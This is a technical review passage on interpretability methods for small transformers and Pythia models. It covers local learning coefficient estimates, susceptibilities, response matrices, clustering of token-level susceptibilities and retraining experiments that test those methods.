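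The one-layer probe is especially prone to this problem. Once the two-layer model learns something that the one-layer model can't, its predictions move away from the target, and weight changes that undo the new skill can lower the loss. Some of the decline after LM3 could come from this effect rather than from heads losing what they had learned about simple sequences. The divergence of the curves is still good evidence that the model had begun to behave differently from a one-layer model, but it is weaker evidence about what happened to the information in each head, so the later checks are essential.

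Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to tell whether a checkpoint is at a local minimum. They trust the order of two estimates more than the values. Lau and colleagues also rely on relative values where they can't calibrate the estimates, and compare models that differ in only one respect.

Estimates most plausibly rank two heads correctly when the heads have the same number of weights and are measured at the same checkpoint, on the same text and with the same settings. The comparison between heads 1:6 and 1:7 meets all these conditions. But in the example with one weight, distances of 0 and 0.05 from the minimum give different estimates although the loss has exactly the same shape, so a correct ranking still isn't guaranteed. Comparing one head's value on code with its value on prose is riskier, because the distance to the nearest minimum may also differ.

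#### Possible solutions

Chen and Murfet offer a partial explanation of why LLC estimates seem to work away from a minimum. If the estimate ignores weak patterns, it effectively measures a simplified loss that contains only the stronger ones. A checkpoint is more likely to be at a minimum of that loss, since the model may have already learned the strong patterns. Their theorem assumes a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, and they had no measurements from large transformers to show whether this limit holds. The argument is less reassuring for a mismatched probe, because the model may have hardly learned the probe's strong patterns.

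Another option is to change the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of nearby weights using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the altered network. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so the checkpoint is at a minimum on any text. Applied to code, the same method would measure how tightly the weights determine the model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are good.

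### LLC changes without a transition

Even a sound estimate may change for reasons unrelated to a new skill. An experimenter tested this with a toy model and posted the results on a forum in May 2026. The model is a small network that compresses several input features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The transition of interest is a jump from about 1.81 to 2 in the effective rank of its weights, which is roughly the number of independent dimensions they use.

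Only about 25% of 20 runs with different random seeds showed a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points. But when the experimenter trained the model on less sparse data, where it keeps only two features and the transition doesn't occur, the LLC drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting. Features also emerged early, around step 700, while the LLC signal accompanied the later jump in rank.

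Other small models have given more favourable results. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) presents theory for the same kind of network, indicating that the LLC determines transitions in a Bayesian learner as it sees more data. Lau and colleagues report that the loss and the LLC moved in steps in opposite directions during ordinary training of this model. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) derives exact formulas for the LLC of another simple type of network and finds that it follows the emergence of generalisation. These results are compatible with the forum test, because a statistic can respond to real transitions and also change when there are none.

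The threefold difference doesn't transfer directly to language models. Changing the sparsity changes the data and therefore the loss, so the two amounts of drift aren't measured on the same scale. Hoogland and colleagues also located their stages by the plateaus in the LLC curve rather than by how far the curve moved. The low share of clean jumps describes how the toy model trains, so it isn't evidence against the LLC.

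The test shows why a rise or fall in the LLC needs a comparison case. For the code probe, a researcher could shuffle the tokens within each file, which keeps the vocabulary of code but destroys most repeated sequences. If the LLC of 1:6 still peaked at the same step on shuffled code, induction probably wouldn't explain the peak.

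## Susceptibilities: how a model responds to a shift towards other text

The data-refined LLC replaces the pretraining mixture with another kind of text, and a checkpoint is seldom at a minimum of the loss on that text. An alternative is to keep the mixture and estimate how the model would respond if the mixture contained slightly more of the other text. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this response a susceptibility. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how strongly a material becomes magnetised in a weak magnetic field.

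### Deriving the susceptibility

Let *q* be the pretraining mixture and *q′* a probe distribution, such as code. Mixing the two gives

$$q_h=(1-h)\,q+h\,q'$$

With *h* = 0.1, 90% of the text comes from the pretraining mixture and 10% is code. Because the loss is an average over text, the loss on the new mixture is

$$\ell_h(w)=(1-h)\,\ell(w)+h\,\ell'(w)=\ell(w)+h\,\Delta(w)$$

where ℓ is the loss on the pretraining mixture, ℓ′ is the loss on the probe text, and Δ = ℓ′ − ℓ is the difference between them.

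A new loss means a new local posterior. The shift multiplies the density at each weight setting by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta(w)}$, so settings that do well on the probe text become more likely. The average of an observable φ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\,e^{-n\beta h\Delta}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-n\beta h\Delta}\right]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ without a subscript is the average over the original local posterior. When *h* is small, $e^{-n\beta h\Delta}$ is close to $1-n\beta h\Delta$. Dividing by $1-n\beta h\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$ is then almost the same as multiplying by $1+n\beta h\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$. Keeping only the terms proportional to *h* leaves

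$$\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\approx\mathbb{E}[\phi]-n\beta h\left(\mathbb{E}[\phi\Delta]-\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and Δ, which is positive when they tend to rise together. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility χ as the rate at which the average changes with *h*, divided by *nβ*:

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\left.\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\right|_{h=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\Delta)$$

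A researcher can therefore predict the effect of a shift in the data without making the shift, using only samples from the original local posterior.

For example, suppose that three samples have these values:

| Sample | φ | Δ | φ × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.00133 |

The covariance is 0.00133 − 0.2 × 0.01 = −0.00067, so the susceptibility is +0.00067. With *nβ* = 30, adding 10% of the probe text should raise the average of φ by 0.1 × 30 × 0.00067 = 0.002, from 0.200 to 0.202. Reweighting the three samples with the exact exponential also gives 0.202.

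### Measuring one head

Baker and colleagues use a separate observable for each attention head. It is the rise in the pretraining loss when only that head's weights change:

$$\phi(v)=\ell(u^*,v)-\ell(u^*,v^*)$$

As before, *v* stands for the head's weights and *u* for all the others. Multiplying the average of φ by *nβ* gives the head's weight-refined LLC on the pretraining mixture. Baker and colleagues therefore describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. The match isn't exact, because the data-refined LLC also changes the loss that the researcher averages. Its full rate of change is

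$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dh}=n\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(w)-\Delta(w^*)\right]+(n\beta)^2\chi$$

and the susceptibility captures only the last term.

The estimate requires two kinds of SGLD chain. One moves only the head's weights, while the other moves all the weights, because a shift in the data affects the whole local posterior. If a bar denotes an average over a chain, the estimate is

$$\hat\chi=-\overline{\phi\Delta}_{\text{head}}+\bar\phi_{\text{head}}\,\bar\Delta_{\text{all}}$$

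Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, point out that this leaves out a scale factor, which differs between heads but is the same for all text. The sizes of raw values therefore can't be compared between heads, but their patterns across texts can. Dividing each head's values by their standard deviation removes the scale factor.

### Per-token susceptibilities

The loss on the probe text is an average over tokens, so the susceptibility is too. For a token *y* after a context *x*, the per-token susceptibility is

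$$\chi_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_{xy}-\ell)$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. Averaging this over the probe distribution gives χ. Baker and colleagues checked the relationship by estimating both sides separately for every head and dataset. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.958. The slope was 9.8, close to the expected 10, since they had estimated the dataset values using a mixture with only 10% probe text.

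The per-token values average to exactly zero over the pretraining mixture, so a matched probe has a susceptibility of zero at every checkpoint, whatever the model has learned. The probe therefore has to differ from the training data, although a matched probe is the natural default for most other checkpoint statistics.

A susceptibility can also be near zero when individual tokens have large effects, because the positive and negative values cancel. In a sample of about 163,000 tokens of web text, which makes up much of the Pile, the positive values for one head added up to 128,026 and the negative ones to −130,095, leaving −2,069. For code, the totals were 171,561 and −145,342, leaving 26,219.

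#### What the sign means

If damaging a head tends to raise both the overall loss and the loss on a token, the head probably helps to predict that token. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, and Baker and colleagues call this expression. If damage tends to raise the overall loss but lower the token's loss, the head seems to hinder its prediction. They call this suppression and associate it with positive susceptibilities.

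However, a positive value can also mean that the head has nothing to do with the token. Suppose that three random changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nats. If we ignore the separate chain for the whole model, the susceptibilities are:

| Effect of the changes on the token's loss | Token's change minus the average change | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Rises twice as much as the average loss | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −0.0067 |
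| Rises as much as the average loss | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Stays the same | −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 | +0.0067 |
| Falls as much as the average loss rises | −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 | +0.0133 |

Baker and colleagues interpret the sign using the covariance with the token's own loss, which would be zero in the third row. But they then subtract each head's average over all tokens, so a zero in their results means a typical token rather than one that the head doesn't affect.

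One of their comparisons suggests that this matters. In a passage from a court opinion, head 1:4 had high positive susceptibilities on repeated pairs of tokens, which they interpret as a sign that the head suppresses such pairs. When they ablated the head by setting its output to zero, the changes in loss showed no such pattern. This result fits a head that is irrelevant to repeated pairs at least as well as one that suppresses them, although other heads can compensate for a missing head and hide its role. Across the heads and datasets they compared, per-token susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the effects of ablation.

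The values depend on context as well as the token. In scientific papers, for example, head 0:0 had positive values for "to" as an ordinary word and negative values for "to" inside a typesetting command.

### The response matrix

A response matrix is a table of susceptibilities with a row for each probe distribution and a column for each head. Elliott and Murfet illustrate it with a simulated magnet, a grid of small spins that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. Walls divide the grid into three regions. The probe spins varied most closely with their own region and hardly at all with a region on the other side of a wall, so the responses alone revealed the magnet's layout.

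In a language model, the heads take the place of the regions, and patterns in the text connect them to the probes. Using Chen and Murfet's mathematical definition of a pattern, Baker and colleagues show that the response matrix *X* is a product of two others:

$$X=CP,\qquad X_{dj}=\sum_\alpha C_{d\alpha}P_{\alpha j}$$

$C_{d\alpha}$ is the amount by which probe *d* shifts pattern α, and $P_{\alpha j}$ is the response of head *j* to that pattern. *C* depends only on the text, so for a fixed set of probes it is the same at every checkpoint. Any change in *X* during training must come from *P*.

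Suppose there are two probes and three patterns:

| Probe | Indentation | Citations | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Court opinions | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At some checkpoint, two heads respond to the patterns as follows:

| Pattern | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Indentation | 2 | 1 |
| Citations | 0 | 3 |
| Rhyme | 0 | 0 |

The response matrix then has the rows (2, 1) for code and (0, 3) for court opinions. If head A learns to handle rhyme and its response to rhyme rises from 0 to 5, both rows stay the same. The matrix doesn't show the model's response to a pattern that no probe excites, however strong that response is. Adding a probe of poems, with a 1 in the rhyme column, would add a row that changes from (0, 0) to (5, 0) when head A learns rhyme.

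Real probes seldom have entries of exactly zero. A large sample of web pages contains some verse, for example, but a weak response to it can be indistinguishable from sampling noise. The entries in *C* measure the difference from the pretraining mixture, so an entry is negative when a probe has less of a pattern than the mixture does, and zero when it has the same amount. If every probe shifts two patterns in the same proportion, the matrix shows only their combined effect.

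The derivation assumes that a probe changes what follows each context but not how common the contexts are. Moving from web pages to code changes both. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) derives a similar formula that doesn't need this assumption, for giving extra weight to a single token in context. According to this formula, tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar susceptibilities. Tokens that differ only in a pattern the model hasn't learned can also have similar susceptibilities.

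Nobody can calculate all the patterns in real text, so *C* and *P* are unknown. Researchers can only analyse *X* and try to infer the patterns from it.

### The experiment with parts of the Pile

Baker and colleagues applied this method to the two-layer transformer from the five-stage analysis. They took 20,000 tokens from each dataset, including 13 subsets of the Pile such as code, court opinions, patents, emails and mathematics problems. For each token, they estimated a susceptibility for every head at the end of training.

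They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation between tokens. They ran it separately for each layer, with these results:

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% |

To interpret a component, they looked at the tokens with the largest values and counted how many belonged to each of six classes: word starts, word parts, word endings, spacing, closing brackets and induction patterns. Labelling components this way requires naming skills in advance, although PCA itself does not.

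Component 1 affects all the heads in the same direction. Its values are broadly positive for word endings, closing brackets and induction patterns, and negative for word starts and spaces. Baker and colleagues suggest that it reflects how the model divides text into words. Some of it may also come from the estimator, because all the heads share the average $\bar\Delta_{\text{all}}$ from the chain that moves all the weights. This average adds the same pattern across tokens to every head, scaled by that head's average loss rise. Repeating the PCA with only the covariance from each head's own chain would show how much this matters.

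Component 2 separates the induction circuit from the other heads. In the second layer, the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 have positive weights and the multigram heads have negative ones. In the first layer, the positive weights belong to the two previous-token heads and a third head, which attends to the current token and also feeds the induction heads. In the text, it contrasts induction patterns with word endings.

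Component 2 explains little of the total variance, but it accounts for 39% of the variance left after component 1 in the first layer and 45% in the second. It also barely changed when the researchers redrew the 20,000 tokens ten times. The best evidence that it is meaningful comes from three more models trained with different random seeds. In all four models, component 2 gave positive weights to the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by other means as the induction circuit.

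Component 3 seems to involve closing brackets. Its positive weights include three heads that earlier ablations linked to bracket matching, but the overall match is less clear than for the induction circuit.

#### What the probes contain

A dataset's name can be a poor guide to what it tests. For head 0:1, the code dataset was to a large extent a probe for spaces. This head stood out from the others on code, with a susceptibility well below zero. The space token contributed roughly 40% of the head's negative total, far more than any other token. Spaces made up about 43,000 of the 163,000 tokens in the code sample, compared with about 32,000 in the court opinions and 16,000 in the posts from the technology forum Hacker News. Baker and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap in negative totals between heads 0:1 and 0:0 to head 0:1's stronger response to spaces.

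None of the 13 subsets consists of novels or film dialogue. Baker and colleagues used a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, including Books3 and the film subtitles, and left out subsets that were too small. A head that had learned to track speakers in a conversation might therefore show little response, even though the small model's training data favours book-like text.

### Susceptibilities during training

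An appendix to the same paper reports the susceptibilities at 29 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 49,900. Each row of the data is now one dataset at one checkpoint, with a column for each of the 16 heads. Three components explain 98% of the variance (85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63%). The first again affects all heads in the same direction. The second has strong negative weights on the multigram heads in the second layer, and the third has strong negative weights on the induction heads in that layer.

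Baker and colleagues present this as a check on the results from the end of training. It uses whole datasets instead of single tokens and still distinguishes the same groups of heads. It is less useful for finding new transitions, because the checkpoints are far apart. Only four checkpoints fall in LM4, the stage in which induction heads form, and six in the 33,000 steps of LM5. A short-lived change in LM5 could easily happen between two checkpoints.

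Plotting each head's susceptibility to each dataset is better for finding transitions than using a component computed from all the checkpoints together, which mostly reflects the largest changes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) instead follows classes of tokens through training.

### Comparison with replacing the data

The data-refined LLC needs a new SGLD run for every probe, because the probe text guides the sampling. Susceptibilities to different probes can all use the same samples. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost for one checkpoint as

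$$mS(T+kF)$$

where *m* is the number of heads, *S* the number of samples, *T* the time for a training step, *k* the number of probes and *F* the time for a forward pass, which computes the loss without updating the weights.

If a training step takes three times as long as a forward pass and the sampler takes one step per sample, 13 probes require the equivalent of 3 + 13 = 16 forward passes per sample with shared sampling. Separate SGLD runs would require 13 × 3 = 39. The difference is much larger when the sampler takes many steps between samples, which makes the samples less alike. Gordon and colleagues took 55 steps between samples for the smallest Pythia model. At that spacing, 13 probes would require 178 forward passes per sample with shared sampling and 2,145 with separate runs.

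Sampling under the pretraining loss also makes it more likely that the checkpoint is near a minimum of that loss. The covariance formula doesn't require a minimum, but interpreting φ as a measure of damage does, because a head that could easily improve might have a negative average φ.

The main disadvantage is that rare skills have little influence on the observable. Take the earlier example of two weights, with a loss of $a^2$ on prose and $b^2$ on code, and suppose that both belong to one head. With 1% code in the mixture, φ is $0.99a^2+0.01b^2$ and hardly depends on *b*. With *nβ* = 30 and γ = 300, the settings used for the small transformer, the covariance of φ with the code loss is about 70 times smaller than with the prose loss. The susceptibility to code is positive, which would suggest suppression, even though *b* only helps with code. A probe made entirely of code doesn't solve this,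 because changing the probe changes Δ but not φ.

One solution is to use the loss on code as the observable too. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses losses on various datasets as observables, and also measures susceptibilities around a distribution other than the training data. Changing the distribution in this way means sampling under a different loss, and the checkpoint may again be far from a minimum of that loss.

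### Costs and sampling problems

For the small transformer, computing dataset susceptibilities at all 29 checkpoints took ten A100 GPUs about 20 hours each, or about 200 GPU-hours. Per-token susceptibilities took much more compute per checkpoint. For the final checkpoints of the four models, they took 16 A100s 50 hours each, or 200 GPU-hours per model, about as much as the dataset susceptibilities took for all 29 checkpoints.

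Baker and colleagues also ran the method on Pythia models, measuring all 384 heads at one checkpoint. This cost about $2,000 for the 410-million-parameter model and $5,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one. At that price, ten checkpoints of the larger model would cost $50,000, and all 154 public ones $770,000. Preliminary work suggests that a subset of the heads may be enough, which would reduce the cost considerably. The number of probes affects the cost less than the number of heads, because each head needs its own SGLD run. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) has since applied susceptibilities to reward models, which score a language model's answers.

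Sampling quality is a more basic concern, which Baker and colleagues call the method's main limitation because the effect of the SGLD settings is poorly understood. Successive samples also resemble each other, and averaging over several chains only partly corrects for this. Elliott and Murfet report a proof that the estimates approach the true susceptibilities as the amount of data grows, *nβ* grows without limit, and β shrinks to zero. The proof concerns exact averages over the local posterior, which SGLD only approximates. The experiments also use modest values of *nβ* (30 for the small transformer and 3 or 10 for Pythia).

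Even a perfect susceptibility estimate describes the local posterior, not the effect of continuing training on slightly different text. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes this distinction and measures that effect directly. Repeating that training would also show how much the response varies, which would be a useful check on susceptibilities.

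There is some evidence that susceptibilities predict the effects of real training. *Patterning* (2026) used them to choose which tokens to give more or less weight during training, in order to change how the induction circuit forms. Elliott and Murfet report that moderate changes in weight had roughly the intended effect. But the experiment chose tokens by their values on component 2, which contrasts induction patterns with other text. Changing the weight of repeated pairs would probably affect the induction circuit even if they were chosen without susceptibilities. A comparison with a simple rule, such as changing the weight of every repeated pair, would show how much the susceptibilities add.

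## Sorting single tokens by pattern: spacing tokens and 510 clusters in Pythia

Per-token susceptibilities describe each token in its context with a list of numbers, one for each attention head. To learn something general from millions of these lists, researchers have to group the tokens. They can define classes in advance, such as brackets or word endings, and average the susceptibilities within each class. They can also group tokens with similar lists and then work out what the tokens in each group have in common. Fixed classes are easy to follow through training, but their averages can hide differences between tokens of the same class.

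### Eight fixed classes

*Embryology of a Language Model* applies both approaches to the small transformer from the five-stage analysis. It uses eight classes, which can overlap:

| Class | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Word start | A space followed by letters |
| Word part | Letters that don't end a word |
| Word end | Letters followed by a space, bracket or punctuation mark |
| Induction pattern | The second token of an uncommon pair that has already appeared in the text |
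| Spacing | Only spaces, tabs or line breaks |
| Delimiter | Brackets, alone or combined with punctuation |
| Formatting | Other structural marks, such as full stops and slashes |
| Numeric | Digits |

For head *j* and class *A*, the average susceptibility is

$$\bar\chi_j(A)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(x,y)\in A}\chi^{\,j}_{xy}$$

The researchers plotted these averages throughout training, using about 2 million tokens. Until step 900, the end of stage LM1, the classes were hard to tell apart. The averages then changed rapidly until about step 9,000, with word starts and word ends moving in opposite directions. For induction patterns, the averages stayed small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly until shortly before step 10,000 and quickly after that. This timing agrees with the five-stage analysis, in which the heads of the induction circuit began to work together in LM2 and the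 induction heads formed in LM4.

A single principal component, in which all heads respond in the same direction, explained 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end. The share left for differences between heads grew about fourfold, from 1.19% to 4.81%.

### An unexpected group of spacing tokens

The researchers also mapped the tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. They took 20,000 tokens from each of 13 subsets of the Pile and used UMAP, a method that places points with similar lists of numbers close together. On the map for step 9,000, some of the spacing tokens had separated from all the others. These tokens followed a run of other spacing tokens, as in indented code. The group later rejoined the main body of the map as a protrusion, which the researchers call the spacing fin. Tokens further out on the fin tended to follow longer runs, and the longest run had 665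 spacing tokens.

UMAP can create false clusters, so the researchers varied its settings widely and ignored anything that did not appear every time. The average susceptibilities, which don't depend on UMAP, also changed with the length of the run.

The paper suggests that the model has learned to count spaces, but doesn't explain how. A simpler possibility is that another space becomes more predictable as a run gets longer, which could produce the same ordering without counting. To test this, a researcher could give the model code in which every line is indented eight spaces and check whether it predicts that the run will end after the eighth space.

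Baker and colleagues missed this group in the same model, although they noticed that spaces dominated one head's response to code. They treated all spacing tokens as one class, so opposite changes in single spaces and long runs of spaces could cancel out.

Baker and colleagues also interpreted only the first three principal components of each layer. When *Embryology of a Language Model* plotted the first three components for both layers together, the fin was indistinguishable from the other spacing tokens. Whatever separates it must therefore lie in the fourth component or later, and the fourth explains only 0.33% of the variance.

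#### The effect of the tokenizer

The small transformer uses only the first 5,000 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary, which makes spaces unusually important. Many words that GPT-2 would represent together with the space before them are split into a separate space token followed by fragments. Long runs of spaces also become many separate tokens, each of which the model has to predict.

Pythia's vocabulary has dedicated tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so the model can predict an eight-space indent as a single token. Learning indentation then means learning which spacing token to predict, and Gordon and colleagues found separate clusters for four-space and eight-space indents in Pythia. The same probe text can therefore test different skills in two models with different tokenizers.

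#### Agreement across four seeds

All four training runs of the small transformer ended with a spacing fin, and the other classes occupied similar regions of the map. The curves for the class averages also had similar shapes, even though different heads did the same jobs in different runs. The spacing tokens temporarily separated from the main body in only two runs, but the researchers compared the runs at the same four steps, so they could have missed a brief separation in the other two.

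### Finding clusters without fixed classes

Gordon and colleagues looked for groups in Pythia-14M without defining them first. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, or 780,000 in total, and computed susceptibilities for 32 components of the trained model. Their clustering method works as follows:

1. Put the values for all components on the same scale, then subtract each token's average. This removes most of the response that the components share, which would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens.
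2. Connect each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight.
3. Choose a token at random and rank the others by how often a random walk from it would visit them. The walk occasionally jumps back to the starting token.
4. Cut the ranking at the point where the tokens above the cut have the lowest conductance, the share of their connections that lead outside the group.
5. Keep the group if it has at least 20 tokens and leaves out more than 1% of the tokens that the walk reached. Set aside the tokens already dealt with and repeat from step 3.

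Suppose the connections within a group of tokens have a total weight of 45, and the group's connections to outside tokens have a total weight of 10. Each internal connection counts twice, once for each end, so the conductance is 10/(90 + 10) = 0.1. A random group has a conductance close to 1, because nearly all its connections lead outside.

This produced 510 clusters, many of which depend on how a token is used. Asterisks for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and opening quotation marks are mostly separate from closing ones. Other clusters group different tokens, such as the letters *h*, *u*, *y*, *o* and *w* when they are variables after a multiplication sign. A language model described the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the descriptions. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

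The average cluster has 976 tokens, so the clusters cover at most 64% of the sample. The rest are mostly in the dense centre, where the method finds no clear boundaries, or are isolated points. A change in how the model handles the unclustered tokens might not show up in any cluster.

As a control, Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis with random weight changes that ignored the loss. They found only 288 clusters, and the map no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The loss therefore contributes information about how the model uses tokens.

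#### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with autoencoder features from Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M. They counted a feature as matching a cluster if it was unusually active, relative to the surrounding text, on at least 80% of the cluster's tokens that they checked. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matching features were unusually active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

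This is good evidence that many of the groups are not specific to susceptibilities. However, some clusters consist almost entirely of one token, like "such" or "www", and would match a feature that only responds to that token. A useful baseline would be the match rate for tokens grouped by identity alone.

#### Larger models

Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the clusters persist in five larger Pythia models. They recomputed the susceptibilities of the same tokens in each model and measured the conductance of the original 510 groups. It was well below 1 in every model, up to 1.4 billion parameters, so tokens from the same cluster tended to stay close together. Clustering each model afresh, however, gave fewer groups:

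| Model | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 |

The larger models have almost certainly not learned fewer patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to additional patterns blur the groups. The number of clusters would be a poor checkpoint statistic because it can fall even when a model distinguishes more patterns.

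### Equal and proportional sampling

Taking the same number of tokens from every subset gives small sources much more influence than they had in training. The table compares Gordon and colleagues' sample with a proportional sample of the same size from the same 13 subsets, based on the weights that Gao and colleagues report for the Pile. The proportional figures are approximate because the weights are based on bytes rather than tokens.

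| Subset | Share of the Pile | Tokens, equal sampling | Tokens, proportional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 18.11% | 60,000 | 199,000 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 14.40% | 60,000 | 159,000 |
| Code (GitHub) | 7.59% | 60,000 | 84,000 |
| Mathematics problems (DM Mathematics) | 1.24% | 60,000 | 14,000 |
| Company emails (Enron) | 0.14% | 60,000 | 1,500 |

If a pattern accounts for one token in 1,000 in the emails and appears nowhere else, equal sampling would collect about 60 examples, enough to form a cluster, while proportional sampling would collect one or two. For a pattern that accounts for one token in 5,000 on web pages, equal sampling would collect about 12 examples, fewer than the minimum of 20, while proportional sampling would collect about 40.

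Even 20 examples may be too few in practice. Each token connects to at least 45 others, so each token in a group of 20 has at least 26 connections to tokens outside the group.

Equal sampling explains some of the more specialised clusters. One contains commas in lists of Enron email addresses, and many others contain parts of algebra problems. So the number of clusters for a subject doesn't measure how much of the model deals with it. Researchers would have to reweight the tokens to estimate how common a pattern is in the training data. A cluster of 300 email tokens corresponds to about eight in the proportional sample.

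Equal sampling is better for finding patterns in small, specialised sources, while proportional sampling is better for finding patterns that are rare within the largest sources. Neither can compensate for missing sources. The nine subsets that Gordon and colleagues left out make up about 29% of the Pile and include all three of its book collections.

### Changing the training data

If these groups reflect what a model has learned from patterns in its training data, changing those patterns should change the groups. *Patterning* tests this by retraining the small transformer.

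In the first experiment, the researchers changed how much individual tokens counted in the training loss. They used each token's value *s* on component 2, which is strongly negative for many induction patterns, to set its weight:

$$m(s)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } s<-2\\ 1+(1-a)\,s/2 & \text{if } -2\le s\le 0\\ 1 & \text{if } s>0\end{cases}$$

With *a* = 4, a token with a value of −3 counts four times as much as usual, and one with a value of −1 counts 2.5 times as much. With *a* = 0, the most strongly negative tokens don't count at all, although they remain in the text that the model reads. The researchers trained four models at each of four settings:

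| Weight *a* | Induction heads | Variance explained by component 2 (one model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 (normal training) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier and more strongly | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier and more strongly; often three | 2.16% |

The induction heads changed as the susceptibilities predicted. The variance explained by component 2 is less informative, because it fell at the highest weight even though more induction heads formed. The intervention also had side effects. With *a* = 0, the average susceptibilities for word parts, word ends, numbers and opening brackets changed somewhat. Normal training gave the lowest loss on the original text.

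For the spacing fin, the researchers edited the training text instead of the weights. They replaced each run of spaces with a single space, or with a single line break if a line break followed the run. They chose this edit from the map rather than calculating it from susceptibilities. The retrained model had no ordered fin, even when tested on the original text with its long runs. The original model did show a fin on this text, so the fin must depend on what the model learned, not only on the test tokens or UMAP. Compared with the original model, the retrained model had slightly higher loss on the original text but almost the same loss on the edited text, so the damage seems to be mostly limited to runs of spaces.

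The researchers then tried to create a new group by replacing each closing curly bracket in the training text, half of the time, with a run of 1 to 50 brackets. The retrained model developed a second fin, with brackets ordered by how many came before them. This is stronger evidence than the removal of the spacing fin, because the researchers predicted a structure that the original model didn't have. But they tested the retrained model on text with the added brackets, so some of the difference on the map comes from the new probe text. Testing the original model on the same text would separate the effect of the probe text from the effect of retraining.

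In a further experiment, an intervention worked for an unexpected reason. Small transformers learned to classify bracket strings as correctly nested or not, using training examples that fitted two rules: checking the nesting, or only counting whether there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. The researchers used susceptibilities to find examples that should raise the local learning coefficient (LLC) of one rule more than the other, which should make training less likely to find that rule. When they added examples meant to discourage nesting, all 100 retrained models learned to count. Examples meant to discourage counting had a weaker effect, raising average accuracy from 0.31 to 0.50 on strings where the rules give different answers. However, these examples mainly lowered the LLC of the nesting rule, while the researchers had expected them to raise the LLC of the counting rule.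 Susceptibilities describe very small shifts in the data, so they can be wrong about changes this large.

### Clusters at earlier checkpoints

Gordon and colleagues clustered only trained models, so they would have missed structure that appeared and then vanished during training. In the small transformer, for example, the spacing tokens separated from the main body at one point but are attached to it in the final map. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also gives evidence of temporary structure in Pythia. It fits a shared set of features to the internal states of several checkpoints. Some low-level features that were important after 1 billion tokens had faded by 286 billion, while features that detect grammatical patterns had become stronger.

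Clustering an early checkpoint has the opposite problem. Gordon and colleagues' formula implies that tokens the model doesn't yet distinguish fall into the same group. Suppose opening and closing quotation marks each have an amount of 1 of one pattern, and amounts of +1 and −1 of a second. If a head's response is 4 to the first pattern and 0 to the second, both kinds of mark have a susceptibility of 4 + 0 = 4 (ignoring a constant). If its response to the second pattern later rises to 3, their susceptibilities become 4 + 3 = 7 and 4 − 3 = 1, and the cluster may split.

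A cluster that splits quickly is therefore a possible sign of a transition. If a cluster stays whole, the model may still have learned the distinction internally. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final internal state into a score for each token. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 preferred "is" to "are". Applying the readout from the end of training to the same internal state reversed the preference. Susceptibilities are based on the loss, which is computed from the readout's scores, so they could miss a distinction that those scores don't yet reflect.

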